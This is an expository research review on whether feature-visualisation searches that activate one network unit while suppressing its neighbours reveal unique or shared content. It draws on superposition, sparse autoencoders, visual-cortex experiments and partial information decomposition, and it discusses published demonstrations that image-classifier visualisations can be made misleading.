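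*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with small networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and reconstruct the list with rectified output units. In one experiment, the network compressed five features into two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, it kept only the two most important. When each feature was zero in 80% of inputs, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

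These arrangements are small cases of the separability problem, with five output units reading from two hidden numbers. In an opposite pair, activating one feature pushes its partner to −1, which rectification turns into zero. The partners can't be clamped as linear units, but suppression separates them perfectly. In the pentagon, adjacent directions are 72 degrees apart, so activating one feature at strength 1 puts its two nearest neighbours at 0.31. Each direction is also a non-negative combination of its two neighbours (1.62 times their sum), so linear output units arranged this way would be inseparable. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks learned a slight negative bias, which removes this interference. With a bias of −0.31, the target's output is 0.69 and the other four are zero. The bias makes the units separable but weakens the target's response, and the trained networks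 compensated with larger weights.

The hidden units differ because each one helps represent several features. Suppose feature F raises hidden units 1 and 2 by 1 each, while feature G raises unit 1 by 1 and lowers unit 2 by 1. Showing F and G together puts unit 1 at 2 and unit 2 at 0. If that is the only way to activate unit 1 alone, the selective image must combine the two features, even if they almost never occur together in photographs. Superposition therefore predicts that a strict selective search over hidden units will often produce strange combinations of features, and that an image prior will often prevent the search from succeeding. No experiment seems to have tested this prediction directly.

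Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their results generalise to real networks. Features may also overlap for reasons other than a shortage of units. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, mentions networks whose features overlap even though there are enough neurons to keep them separate. It also lists, as possible explanations, correlations in natural data and redundancy from training methods such as dropout, which switches off random units during training.

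### How co-occurrence turns into overlap

Correlations in the data can cause overlapping weights, so the two explanations for correlated units aren't independent. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on pairs of features that were always active together but varied independently in strength. When the networks had enough dimensions, they placed the two features of a pair at right angles. With three pairs in two dimensions, they placed the features of each pair side by side. When features were active more often, pairs began to merge, and the network represented only $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$, discarding the difference between $a$ and $b$. After a pair merges, no later unit can respond to $a$ but not to an equal amount of $b$, because the information that distinguished them is gone.

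In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied the same process with real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the" and "of", and listed which of them each passage contained. They then trained a network to compress this list and reconstruct it. When the network compressed the list to 200 numbers, words with related meanings clustered in similar directions. With 800 numbers, the clusters were weaker, but they returned when the team added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

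Overlap between correlated properties can be useful. If "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, a network that lets "December" contribute to the "Christmas" output will usually be right, and needs smaller weights than one that keeps the words apart. With more hidden numbers, the months moved closer to right angles with one another, but the Roman numerals from one to ten still overlapped. So whether two correlated properties stay separable can depend on the size of the layer and how often each property occurs, as well as on their correlation.

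The word "Beatles" is an extreme example. The network reconstructed it very badly when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of held-out passages that contained it. Much of the "Beatles" output's activation therefore comes from words that usually accompany "Beatles". A search that had to raise this output while suppressing the outputs for the band members' surnames would probably do poorly, even though "Beatles" is a separate entry in the input list. The network is simple, and Prieto and colleagues present it as a controlled setting, not as a model of everything in a language model.

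Sparse autoencoders can introduce overlap between units. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data from five features at right angles to each other. Each feature was active in 40% of inputs, so an average of two were active per input, and the first feature correlated positively with each of the other four. An autoencoder allowed an average of two active units per input recovered all five features. When the limit was 1.8, the units for the other four features each mixed in some of the first. Training had started from the correct solution but moved away from it because mixing the features reduced the reconstruction error.

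*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports a similar effect when the autoencoder has too few units. In a toy case with two correlated features, an autoencoder with one unit could mix them, depending on the training penalty, while one with two units learned them correctly. In autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 units trained on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, the mixing fell sharply as the number of units grew but never reached zero. If a search struggles to separate two autoencoder units, the overlap may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the language model. In the example with five features, each of the four affected units still has a feature that the other three lack, so an input with only that feature would separate it from them.

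### Telling the two causes apart

Wide layers appear highly redundant. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 512 units in its last hidden layer. About 100 of these units, chosen at random, were enough to classify the training images almost perfectly. A linear function of such a subset could also predict the whole layer's activations with very little error, and the remaining error looked like independent noise. This redundancy appeared only in networks trained with weight decay until they made no errors on the training images.

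Doimo and colleagues found that each unit is nearly a linear combination of 100 others. They fitted and tested this formula on CIFAR-10 images, across which the layer's activations vary in only about 12 independent ways, so clamping those 100 units may not nearly fix the target on a synthesised input. The formula could hold because the weights overlap, or because the properties that would break it never occur separately in CIFAR-10.

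Research on compressing networks has the same limitation for this purpose. *Frivolous Units* (2019) counts redundant units by checking which activations are linearly dependent across a data set, and *Exploiting Non-Linear Redundancy for Neural Model Compression* (2020) predicts each unit's activation from its neighbours' over the data distribution. That is the right standard for compression, because the smaller network only has to match the original on similar data, but a selective search can produce inputs unlike that data.

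An experimenter could distinguish the causes by fitting the formula on photographs and then testing it on synthesised images. If A computes $x_1$, B computes $x_2$, and the two correlate at 0.9, the best prediction of A on the data is 0.9 times B, which explains 81% of A's variance. On the input (1, 0), this formula predicts 0, but A is 1. A formula that fails in this way reflects properties that merely occur together. If the formula holds on every synthesised image, the units' weights probably overlap. If the same combination can be found in the weights themselves, there is no need to search for an image on which the formula fails.

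## If no input separates a unit, is its content shared?

When a search can't find an input that activates a unit without its neighbours, it is tempting to conclude that the unit conveys nothing of its own. To get from the failed search to that conclusion, one needs four premises:

1. The search found no permitted input that activates the target unit while the off-target units stay within their limits.
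2. The search would have found such an input if one existed.
3. The permitted inputs include all the inputs that matter.
4. A unit that never responds without its neighbours conveys nothing that they do not.

The failed search establishes only the first of these.

Neuroscientists already use this kind of search to draw conclusions about content. Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2024), in *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*, fitted models to brain scans of eight people and used them to predict how eight visual areas would respond to 73,000 photographs. For each pair of areas, they looked for photographs that drive both, suppress both, or drive one and suppress the other. They explicitly assume that aligned responses indicate shared content and opposite responses indicate unique content. For most pairs they found photographs that align the responses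 and others that separate them, so two areas that agree on some images may still be separated by others.

Six new volunteers then viewed the photographs chosen for V1 and V4. Nearly everything worked as predicted, but the photographs meant to drive V4 while suppressing V1 did not raise V4's average response significantly above its baseline. They did lower V1's response without lowering V4's, so they still separated the two areas. Someone who saw only that they failed the stricter test of driving V4 above its baseline might have concluded that V4 has no content apart from V1's.

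### Similar units are harder to separate

If shared content makes selective searches fail, units that respond alike should be the hardest to separate. Gifford and colleagues found this pattern for whole visual areas. In the hierarchy from V1 to V4, areas more steps apart had less correlated average responses, and photographs could separate them more strongly. Further up, areas that respond to bodies and faces were harder to separate from each other than from areas that respond to scenes.

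Errors in the predictive model could produce the same pattern. If two areas respond alike to the photographs used for fitting, the model will give them similar weights. It is then hard to find an image that separates them in the model, even if the areas themselves would respond differently to some image outside the fitting set.

Part of the pattern also follows from arithmetic, because the search chose from a fixed collection of photographs. If two areas respond almost equally to every photograph in that collection, none of the photographs can separate them by much.

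The experiments on inferior temporal cortex by Gaziv and colleagues seem to give more direct evidence, because their search found no alteration that moved the target when the budget for unintended change was zero. With larger budgets, the model's ratio of intended to unintended change stayed below 10 to 1. Gaziv and colleagues attribute both results to correlations between the sites.

However, a ratio measured at one budget, or limit on the neighbour's activation, doesn't show how separable two units are. For example, suppose two linear units have weights with a cosine of 0.9, and inputs have length 1. With a budget of 0.2, the target can reach 0.61, a ratio of 3 to 1. With a budget of 0.1 it can reach 0.52, or 5 to 1, and with 0.05 it can reach 0.48, or nearly 10 to 1. The ratio keeps rising as the budget shrinks because the target can still reach 0.44 when the neighbour stays at 0. A ceiling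 of 10 to 1 would indicate shared content only if it persisted however small the budget became.

The ceiling of 10 to 1 may not hold for all the model's own predictions. These included intended movements of up to about 8 standard deviations, with budgets of at most 0.5. If the search kept within its budget, the ratio for the largest movements was at least 16 to 1, so 10 to 1 is probably an average.

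### Would the search have found a separating input?

A selective search has more conditions to meet than one that only drives the target, so it may need more steps. If the step limit was chosen for ordinary activation maximisation, some unfinished searches may be recorded as failures.

More steps would not have helped with the zero budget. Suppose the target computes $x_1$ and its neighbour computes $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. The input (0.8, −0.6) puts the target at 0.8 and the neighbour at exactly 0, so the two are easy to separate. Now let a search start at (0, 0) and take steps of length 0.01, with a penalty of one million for each unit of off-target movement, which is the weight Gaziv and colleagues used. The search proceeds as follows:

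- At the start the neighbour hasn't moved, so there is no penalty, and the first step simply raises the target. It leads to (0.01, 0), where the neighbour is at 0.006.
- The penalty now outweighs everything else, so the second step goes straight against the neighbour's gradient. It leads to (0.004, −0.008), where the neighbour is at −0.004.
- The third step corrects this in the opposite direction and returns to (0.01, 0).

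The search then alternates between these two points. Over 5,000 steps, the number that Gaziv and colleagues typically used, the target gains less than a ten-thousandth more. An experimenter who saw only the outcome would report that no input changes the target without changing the neighbour.

Nobody has shown that this happened in the IT search, but correlation between the sites is not a sufficient explanation either. Gaziv and colleagues whitened the model's outputs, which is possible only if no output is an exact linear combination of the others over the photographs. When outputs are imperfectly correlated, a search can normally change one somewhat while holding the others fixed. A better search would remove from each step the part that lies along the neighbours' gradients. In the two-unit example, the first step would then already point towards (0.8, −0.6).

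Searching without gradients also avoids the problem. Gifford and colleagues looked for photographs that separate the average responses of two areas. They could compare the predictions for all 73,000 photographs in their collection, so the search could not miss one that was there. The second premise is then true by construction, but the conclusion depends entirely on whether the collection includes the inputs that matter.

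Failure in a brain can also have other causes. Gaziv and colleagues give three possible reasons why the monkeys' responses were less selective than the model predicted: each animal's visual system may have peculiarities that no single network captures, the network may describe the visual system incorrectly for every animal, or the fitted weights may match the network's units to the recorded sites inaccurately. Random variation in firing also inflates the measured off-target movement, even when the images work perfectly, so the team estimated this effect and subtracted it.

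None of these explanations applies when a program searches an artificial network directly, but the search may still be poor or the choice of inputs narrow.

### Which inputs matter?

The answer depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Ordinary photographs are enough to test whether a unit adds information about ordinary photographs. If a scan of a very large collection finds none that activates the unit without its neighbours, a strange synthetic pattern that does so matters little. The pattern does matter to an experimenter who wants to know what the unit computes, because the network may respond to it in a way that photographs never reveal. The picture of bare short horns that separates the hartebeest unit from the impala unit, for example, is relevant to what the units compute but hardly to what they add about ordinary photographs.

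Gifford and colleagues repeated the search with 50,000 ImageNet photographs and with 26,107 photographs of single objects, and found the same pattern. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't come from one collection's choice of scenes. But all three collections consist of photographs, so they all lack any combinations of properties that photographs never show.

For V1 and V4, the team also used an image generator. An algorithm bred new images until the predicted responses passed a threshold, then simplified the images while keeping the responses past it. In ten independent runs, the images that drove V4 and suppressed V1 all showed small object-like shapes on a plain background. A generator can produce only the images it has learned to generate, so a failed search would have been evidence only about those images.

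### A unit that never responds alone

Suppose a search really has covered every input, and the target never responds without its neighbours. It can still convey something that they don't.

Suppose unit A is active when a picture contains wheels, and unit B when it contains windows. Each is active in half of all pictures, independently of the other. The target T, which might respond to cars, is active only when both A and B are, so T = A AND B. A rectified unit that computes $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ from their activations $a$ and $b$ behaves like this if neither activation can exceed 1.

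No picture activates T without also activating A. But A is a poor guide to T, because half the pictures with wheels have no windows. Information theory measures how poor. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. T is active in a quarter of pictures, so learning its state conveys

$$H(T) = -\tfrac14 \log_2 \tfrac14 - \tfrac34 \log_2 \tfrac34 = 0.811 \text{ bits}$$

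If A is inactive, T must be inactive too, so no uncertainty about T remains. If A is active, T is equally likely to be active or inactive, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Each case occurs half the time, so 0.5 bits remain on average. A therefore conveys 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about T, and by symmetry so does B. Together, A and B determine T and convey all 0.811 bits.

So T's activity is fully predictable from A and B together, but either one alone provides less than half the information about it. Any claim that T's content is shared must specify which units share it.

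### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to divide up such quantities, called partial information decomposition. It splits what two sources convey about a variable into three kinds of information:

- Redundant information is available from either source. If A and B are both copies of T, all the information about T is redundant.
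- Unique information is available from one source only. If A is a copy of T and B never changes, all of it is unique to A.
- Synergistic information is available only from both sources together. If T is active when exactly one of A and B is, neither tells us anything about T alone, but together they determine it.

Write $R$ for the redundant information, $U_A$ and $U_B$ for the unique information, and $S$ for the synergistic information. Then

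$$I(T; A, B) = R + U_A + U_B + S, \qquad I(T; A) = R + U_A, \qquad I(T; B) = R + U_B$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that the sources convey about T. These are three equations with four unknowns, so another rule has to fix one of them. For the wheels and windows, the equations give $U_A = U_B = 0.311 - R$ and $S = 0.189 + R$, which leaves $R$ free to take any value from 0 to 0.311.

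Researchers have argued for both ends of this range. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) sets $R$ to zero, arguing that A and B are independent and so have no information in common to convey. A and B then each have 0.311 bits of unique information, and 0.189 bits are synergistic. *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach* (2015) reports three methods that instead give 0.311 bits of redundant information, no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergistic information. It explains that independent sources can still share information because of the mechanism that produces the output. For example, if a picture has neither wheels nor windows, either A or B alone is enough to show that T is inactive.

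In *Quantifying unique information*, Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) give a practical reason for the second answer. They say that A has unique information about T if there is some decision for which seeing A gives a higher expected reward than seeing B. Here A and B are related to T in exactly the same way, so seeing one never gives a higher expected reward than seeing the other, and neither has unique information. They also say that Williams and Beer's redundancy measure has serious flaws, although it gives the same 0.311 bits in this example.

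Interaction information, an older measure, avoids the dispute because it measures only the difference $S - R$, which is the same on both readings. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) notes that this measure gives only 0.189 bits of synergy for the AND rule.

Researchers still disagree about which measure to use. Riedl and Rosas (2026) write in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that some of the requirements behind competing measures are incompatible, so researchers have to choose a measure to suit their problem. They also say that the full decomposition becomes intractable for six or more variables, which rules it out for a layer of 256 channels. A claim such as "40% of this unit's content is shared" therefore means little unless it specifies the measure and the few units it covers.

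One conclusion about T and A doesn't depend on the measure. T conveys something that A does not, even though no picture activates T without A. As Williams and Beer point out, the decomposition changes with the variable that the information is about. So far that variable has been T's own activity. Suppose instead that it is whether the picture contains windows, and the sources are T and A. T conveys 0.311 bits about windows, but A conveys none, because wheels and windows are independent. Redundant information can't exceed what A conveys, so all 0.311 bits are unique to T.

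### When even all the neighbours together are not enough

With B in the layer, T is no longer the only unit with information about windows. But the fourth premise can still fail when the search includes every neighbour. Suppose T needs wheels, windows and a taxi sign, the sign also appears independently in half the pictures, and no other unit in the layer responds to it. T still never responds without A and B, but it is now the only unit with any information about the sign.

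| T is active when | Information in T (bits) | Conveyed by A alone | Conveyed by A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B are both active | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| exactly one of A and B is active | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B are both active and there is a taxi sign | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

No input in these cases can activate T while A and B are both silent, so a search that suppresses the neighbours fails in the same way on all four units. Yet A and B convey all the information about T in three cases and only about half in the last.

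A search that clamps the neighbours can distinguish the taxi unit from the other three. Suppose the search starts from a picture of a car with no taxi sign, so that A and B are active and T is not, and then tries to activate T while holding A and B at their starting activity. This can succeed for the taxi unit, by adding the sign, but it must fail for the other three from any starting picture, because fixing A and B also fixes T. More generally, the neighbours determine the target exactly when no two inputs produce the same activity in the neighbours and different activity in the target. A clamping search looks for such a pair of inputs. Its failure from many starting images is therefore much better evidence of shared content than a failure to suppress the neighbours.

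For this reason, the zero-budget result of Gaziv and colleagues, who clamped the off-target sites, would be the right kind of evidence if their search were reliable. The 2019 V4 experiments suppressed the neighbours instead, so even a perfect search could not have distinguished the taxi unit from a copy of A.

A target unit may still be useful to the network even if its neighbours' activations fully determine its own. The best linear formula for the car unit from A and B explains only two thirds of its variance. If the car unit were removed, a later unit that only adds up activations could not fully replace it using A and B, even though they contain all its information.

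### Tests that make a failure informative

The most direct way to test whether a search would have found a separating input is to run it on a pair of units that certainly has one. In an artificial network, this doesn't require retraining, because a program can compute extra units that don't feed into anything else in the network. If two units $p$ and $q$ are uncorrelated over photographs, have equal variance, and have a known image that activates $q$ but not $p$, one can add a target that computes $0.9p + 0.44q$ and use $p$ as its neighbour. The target and $p$ correlate at 0.9, and the known image separates them. Changing the weights to $0.99p + 0.14q$ raises the correlation to 0.99 and makes the task harder. If the search succeeds at 0.9 but not at 0.99, its failure on a real unit rules out only the easier kind of separation.

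Adding an exact copy of the target unit to the layer tests for the opposite error, in which the search finds a separation that doesn't exist. The search should then fail, and if it seems to succeed, the limits are too loose or the scaling is wrong. For example, if the copy's activations are scaled to half the size, the raw difference between the two units is positive for any image that activates the target. Standardising both units removes this false success.

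Researchers can't plant a duplicate unit in a monkey, but they can fit two models of the same recording site to separate data. Gaziv and colleagues showed each photograph used for fitting twice, so one model could be fitted to responses from the first showings and another to responses from the second. If a search finds images that raise one model's prediction while clamping the other's, the size of that separation indicates how far noise in the fitting data can mislead the search.

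Restarts help when a search's success depends on its starting point. If a search finds an existing separating input from 60% of starting points, a single failure is weak evidence that none exists, but five failures in a row would happen only 1% of the time. The planted pairs give an estimate of this success rate. Thirty failures without a success would suggest that the rate is below about 10%. Restarts don't help when every run has the same fault. The search that bounced between two points would do so from any starting image if it clamps the neighbour at its starting value.

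To test whether the image prior caused the failure, one can repeat the search with the prior's weight reduced to a tenth, a hundredth and finally zero. If a separating image appears only when the prior is weak, the units respond to different properties, but those properties usually occur together in natural-looking images. If none appears even without the prior, the prior did not cause the failure.

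The off-target budget also needs more than one setting. If the target is a copy of its neighbour, halving the budget halves the target's highest response, so the response approaches zero as the budget shrinks. If the target is separable, the response levels off above zero. Testing several small budgets can distinguish these cases while avoiding the numerical problems of a budget of exactly zero. Gaziv and colleagues plotted response against budget for their model, but averaged the curve over all 637 combinations of outputs. An average can level off even if some combinations go to zero, so each target needs its own curve.

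It also helps to test pairs of units before whole layers. In a layer of 256 channels, each target has 255 possible partners. If no input separates the target from one partner, no input will separate it from a larger group that includes that partner, so the experimenter can look for shared content in that pair first. Success with every partner doesn't guarantee success with all of them at once. For example, a unit that is active only when exactly one of A and B is active can be separated from either, but not from both together. The experimenter can therefore add partners one at a time, starting with those that correlate most with the target, until the search fails. The resulting group may be small enough to examine directly, for example by fitting a non-linear formula that predicts the target from the group's activations. If the formula also holds on synthesised images not used in the fitting,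 shared content becomes the most likely explanation of the failure.

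## If an input does separate a unit, has its unique content been found?

A unit can be the only active one in its layer and still carry no information that its neighbours don't. Suppose unit A is active when a picture contains wheels, and the target unit is active exactly when A is not. Any picture without wheels activates the target and leaves A silent, so a search that suppresses the neighbours succeeds, even though the target's activity can be predicted entirely from A's.

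A successful clamping search rules this case out, because it produces two inputs that differ in the target's activity but not in any neighbour's. But the inputs may differ in a way that never occurs in ordinary pictures, or that nobody can see.

### Separation by patterns too faint to notice

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a pattern can shift each of them very slightly in the direction that raises the target's activation, so that the small effects add up. Near a given image, a pattern that follows the target's gradient changes the activation about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as much as random noise of the same strength typically does. If the neighbour's gradient has a cosine of 0.9 with the target's, the best pattern that leaves the neighbour unchanged is still 169 times as effective as the noise. A change too small to see can therefore separate two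 units with similar gradients. Adversarial attacks on classifiers also rely on many small changes adding up.

The pattern that separates the target from the other units may not appear in photographs, even approximately. The target may then have unique information across all possible images but none across the photographs, as with the hartebeest unit when the horns are always out of the frame.

Gaziv and colleagues found that faint patterns can also shift activity in brains, moving recorded sites in inferior temporal cortex by several standard deviations with image changes that looked nearly imperceptible. The changes varied in structure and depended strongly on both the starting photograph and the target. The team judged these properties by looking at the images and did not test observers. They suggest that many states of this brain area may accompany much the same percept. If so, a strong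 and fairly selective response needn't correspond to anything the animal would notice.

The dependence on the starting photograph makes it hard to read an alteration as a picture of the target's own feature. Such a picture should usually raise the target's response at least a little when added to other photographs. In the model of Gaziv and colleagues, however, no single alteration had a net effect across the 50 photographs tested. The team never showed these fixed alterations to the monkeys.

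It isn't conclusive, however, because alterations that differ in their pixels may still have something in common. Each might strengthen a curve wherever its photograph already has a faint one. A single fixed pattern would then fail, even though "stronger curves" would accurately describe what raises the target's activity. To check for this, one could compare how the alterations change activity in the network's intermediate layers, where units may respond to curves in many positions.

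Gaziv and colleagues also ran seven ordinary Adobe Photoshop enhancements through their model. These had much weaker predicted effects in the chosen directions than the model's alterations, and generally larger side effects. Nobody designed the enhancements to target a particular site, so the comparison shows only that generic editing doesn't affect one site selectively. A visible edit designed for one site might do much better.

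### Why one-hot images might show less

The V4 experiments were more encouraging. Bashivan and colleagues observed that images built to drive one site while suppressing the others had fewer identifiable features than "stretch" images, which only had to drive the target. One explanation is that a stretch image contains everything that excites the target, including features that also excite its neighbours, and that suppressing the neighbours removes these shared features, leaving only what the target alone responds to.

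The toy antelope units behave this way. The best image for the hartebeest unit is mostly body shape with a little short horn, and subtracting the impala unit leaves only the horns. If V4 sites work similarly, a successful selective search should produce a sparser image.

But this observation also rested on visual inspection, and the one-hot images may just be less developed patterns, because the search had to satisfy many sites at once. They pushed their targets past the natural maximum less often than stretch images did. One could test this explanation by saving the stretch image at an earlier step, when its predicted effect on the target equals that of the finished one-hot image, and asking people who don't know which is which to list what they see in each. If the stretch image still has more identifiable features, the penalty has removed more than a weaker response would explain.

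### What synthesised images reveal about ordinary inputs

Synthesised images are supposed to isolate the cause of a unit's activity, which photographs often leave unclear. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can use this.

They used channel averages from nine layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 as the units. For each unit, they chose a photograph that activated it strongly and made two copies, each with a square covering a different place. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and had to pick the copy that activated it more. Depending on the condition, the references were synthesised images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except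 at the most important patch. A control group saw no references. Each condition had 50 crowdsourced participants, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

People who saw synthesised images were right 67% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 68%), compared with 60% for people who saw no reference images and 66–67% for those who saw other kinds. Two of the researchers, who took the test as experts, did about as well with one kind of image as with another. So synthesised images help somewhat in predicting what matters in a photograph, but no more than a set of photographs does. These images came from ordinary activation maximisation. Nobody seems to have run the same test with selective images, which could do better or worse.

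An adversary who alters the network can make a unit's synthesised image completely unrelated to what the unit responds to in ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a six-unit circuit that does this. One unit responds to feathers, one responds to doughnuts, and a third is a classifier trained to tell photographs from the images that arise during a gradient search. Two more units act as gates, so that the final unit copies the feather unit on photographs and the doughnut unit during a search. Visualising the final unit therefore produces doughnuts, although it responds to feathers in every photograph that the classifier recognises as one. With such circuits throughout the last layer of InceptionV1, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

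Their other construction needs no classifier, and it matters more for selective searches. In one layer of a ResNet-50, they added to each of the 512 units a term that stays at zero on natural images and becomes active only at the very high activations that synthesised images reach. All 512 visualisations then looked nearly identical, and accuracy didn't change. Such a term could also produce a false separation. If it were added to only one of two identical units, a search that drove activations high enough could separate them, even though they agree on every natural image.

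Photographs are not a complete safeguard against tampering either. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023), Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues retrained AlexNet so that the photographs that had most activated each channel of its fifth convolutional layer no longer did, while accuracy dropped by less than half a percentage point. Unlike the doughnut circuit, this attack changes how the channels respond to photographs.

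Ordinary training isn't designed to deceive anyone, so the more important case is a network that nobody has manipulated. Geirhos and colleagues compared activity in every layer of one such network, InceptionV1. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. A good synthesised image of a cat should score near 1 against cat photographs. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the synthesised images scored near 0, which means a synthesised cat resembled real cats no more than a photograph of a pizza did. Similarity rose only in the last third.

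This result is a serious problem for pictures that are supposed to explain how the network recognises cats, though it covers only output units in one network, with one visualisation method. It doesn't contradict a successful separation, because a synthetic image can produce a real, high "cat" activation by an unusual route through the network. But we can't infer from that route how the network processes ordinary images.

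Geirhos and colleagues also prove that a unit's extremes, by themselves, guarantee very little about its other responses. Suppose somebody knows the image that activates a unit most, the image that activates it least, and both activations. For neural networks in general, there is always another unit with exactly the same extremes for which the best prediction does no better than guessing the midpoint every time. Two linear units already show the problem. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and let the units compute

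$$0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

Both functions reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), but at (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. Knowing where a function peaks and bottoms out therefore doesn't determine its other values. A selective image has the same limitation, because it shows which input makes the difference between target and neighbour greatest but not how large the difference is for other inputs.

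The proof concerns guarantees, so the extremes may still be informative about the units that training produces. There is some evidence that they are, although they leave more than three quarters of the variation in responses unexplained. Karantzas and colleagues, in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, took the photographs that most and least activated each V4 neuron in a predictive model. They measured how closely 200,000 other images resembled these photographs using DreamSim, an existing network tuned to match human judgements of similarity. Resemblance to the two extremes explained 23% of the variance in the predicted responses of neurons that respond to many images, and 13% in more selective neurons. With random images in place of the extremes, the figures were 4% and 2%.

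### Does suppression add what the neighbours dislike?

The same study contains the best evidence on images that suppress a neuron's firing. Many neurons in the visual cortex fire steadily when the monkey looks at a blank grey screen, so an image can push their firing below that baseline as well as above it. By the researchers' criterion, 168 of the 205 V4 neurons with a good model and 315 of the 443 V1 neurons responded in this graded way. The rest stay near their baseline for most images and leave little room for suppression.

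The graded neurons' least activating images were about as coherent as their most activating ones, whereas they would have been a random assortment if nothing in particular suppressed these neurons. The photographs that least activated a V4 neuron shared a texture, colour or contour, which often seemed unrelated to the feature that excited the neuron. The recordings support this to some extent. Among 75 test images for V1 and 150 for V4, the image that the model ranked lowest for a graded neuron typically brought its recorded response below baseline.

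A search for a selective input can exploit suppression by adding image content that lowers the neighbours' activations but has no effect on the target. The resulting image then partly reflects what suppresses the neighbours.

The antelopes can show how far this can go. Let the hartebeest unit compute $3c + s$ as before, where $c$ is body shape and $s$ short horns. Now suppose that water, $w$, suppresses the impala unit, so that it computes $3c + l - 2w$. The objective that subtracts the second from the first becomes

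$$(3c + s) - (3c + l - 2w) = s - l + 2w$$

If properties can't be negative, the best image of size 1 has 0.45 of short horns and 0.89 of water. It is mostly water, to which the hartebeest unit doesn't respond. A labeller would probably conclude that the target responds to lakes.

Clamping the impala unit does not solve this, even though the search then gains nothing by pushing the unit lower. If the search has to hold the impala unit at exactly zero, the best image has 0.48 of body shape, 0.52 of short horns and 0.71 of water. The body shape raises both units, and the water cancels that increase in the impala unit only. The target reaches 1.94, compared with 0.45 under the plain difference, but water is still the largest ingredient. Setting the impala unit's negative values to zero before subtracting it gives the same image.

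In an artificial network, it is easy to find which parts of a selective image are there to suppress neighbouring units, by removing each part in turn and recomputing both activations. Removing the water leaves the target at 1.94 but raises the impala unit from 0 to 1.43, so the water is there to suppress the impala unit. Removing the horns lowers the target by 0.52 and leaves the impala unit unchanged, as one would expect if the horns were part of the target's own content. In deep networks the parts interact, so it is worth removing them in combination too.

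Such a clean division isn't always possible in cortex. Karantzas and colleagues took the images that most excited one neuron and examined the predicted responses of others in the same area. Extreme responses were more common than moderate ones, and strong activation was the most common. Images that least activated a neuron tended to push others towards either extreme. This pattern held when the images came from one monkey's neurons and the responses from another's. The same feature may therefore excite the target and suppress a neighbour, so removing it would change both responses.

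### Looking for the same contrast in photographs

If a separating image shows something that the target adds on ordinary inputs, some photographs should show it too. One can check this by running a large collection of photographs through the network, standardising the activations, and sorting the photographs by the target's activation minus that of its most active neighbour. In the antelope case, short horns should be common at the top of the list and rare lower down. If the difference is never large, the separation found with synthetic images applies only to unusual inputs.

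Short horns might always appear with dry grass in photographs, which would make it hard to tell which one drives the target unit. The synthesised image can suggest which of the two to edit. If it suggests the horns, and painting them out of the photographs removes the target's lead while painting out the grass doesn't, the synthesised image and the edited photographs agree, and they are quite different sources of evidence.

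The comparison that Geirhos and colleagues made across layers could serve as a further check. It would compare the selective image with photographs on which the target unit responds more strongly than the others, and with photographs on which it doesn't. If the selective image resembles the first group no more than the second throughout the earlier layers, the network has probably separated the units through processing that photographs don't trigger. Geirhos and colleagues warn that passing their check doesn't prove reliability, and they recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network rather than confirming a hypothesis about it.

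### Repeating the search

A feature should reappear when synthesis starts from different noise, but it is hard to judge whether two images show the same feature. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* compares varied images, synthesised to drive the same mouse neuron, with controls that were closer in pixels to the neuron's single best image. The controls made by randomly changing the best image drove the neurons only 55% as strongly as the varied images did, so pixel distance was a poor guide to what mattered to the neuron. The average difference was clear, but it was statistically significant in only 36.8% of individual neurons, and in 20.8% after correction for the number of tests.

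Two selective images from different starts may differ in their pixels and still separate the units by the same feature. Checking whether the same edit removes the target's lead in both images is a better test than comparing their pixels. If every restart separates the units by a different means, each separation is real, but there is no single feature to report.

The experimenter should also vary the image prior, since it may have supplied the feature. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes a suitable design, in which two searches ran in parallel for the same monkey neuron or group of neurons, each with a different generator network. One used BigGAN, which produces recognisable objects, and the other used DeePSim, whose images are freer in form. The researchers mixed the images from both searches at random, so that a drowsy monkey or a deteriorating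 recording would affect both alike. If the same design were used to find inputs that drive one unit and suppress others, the experimenter would put most trust in features that appear in the images from both generators.

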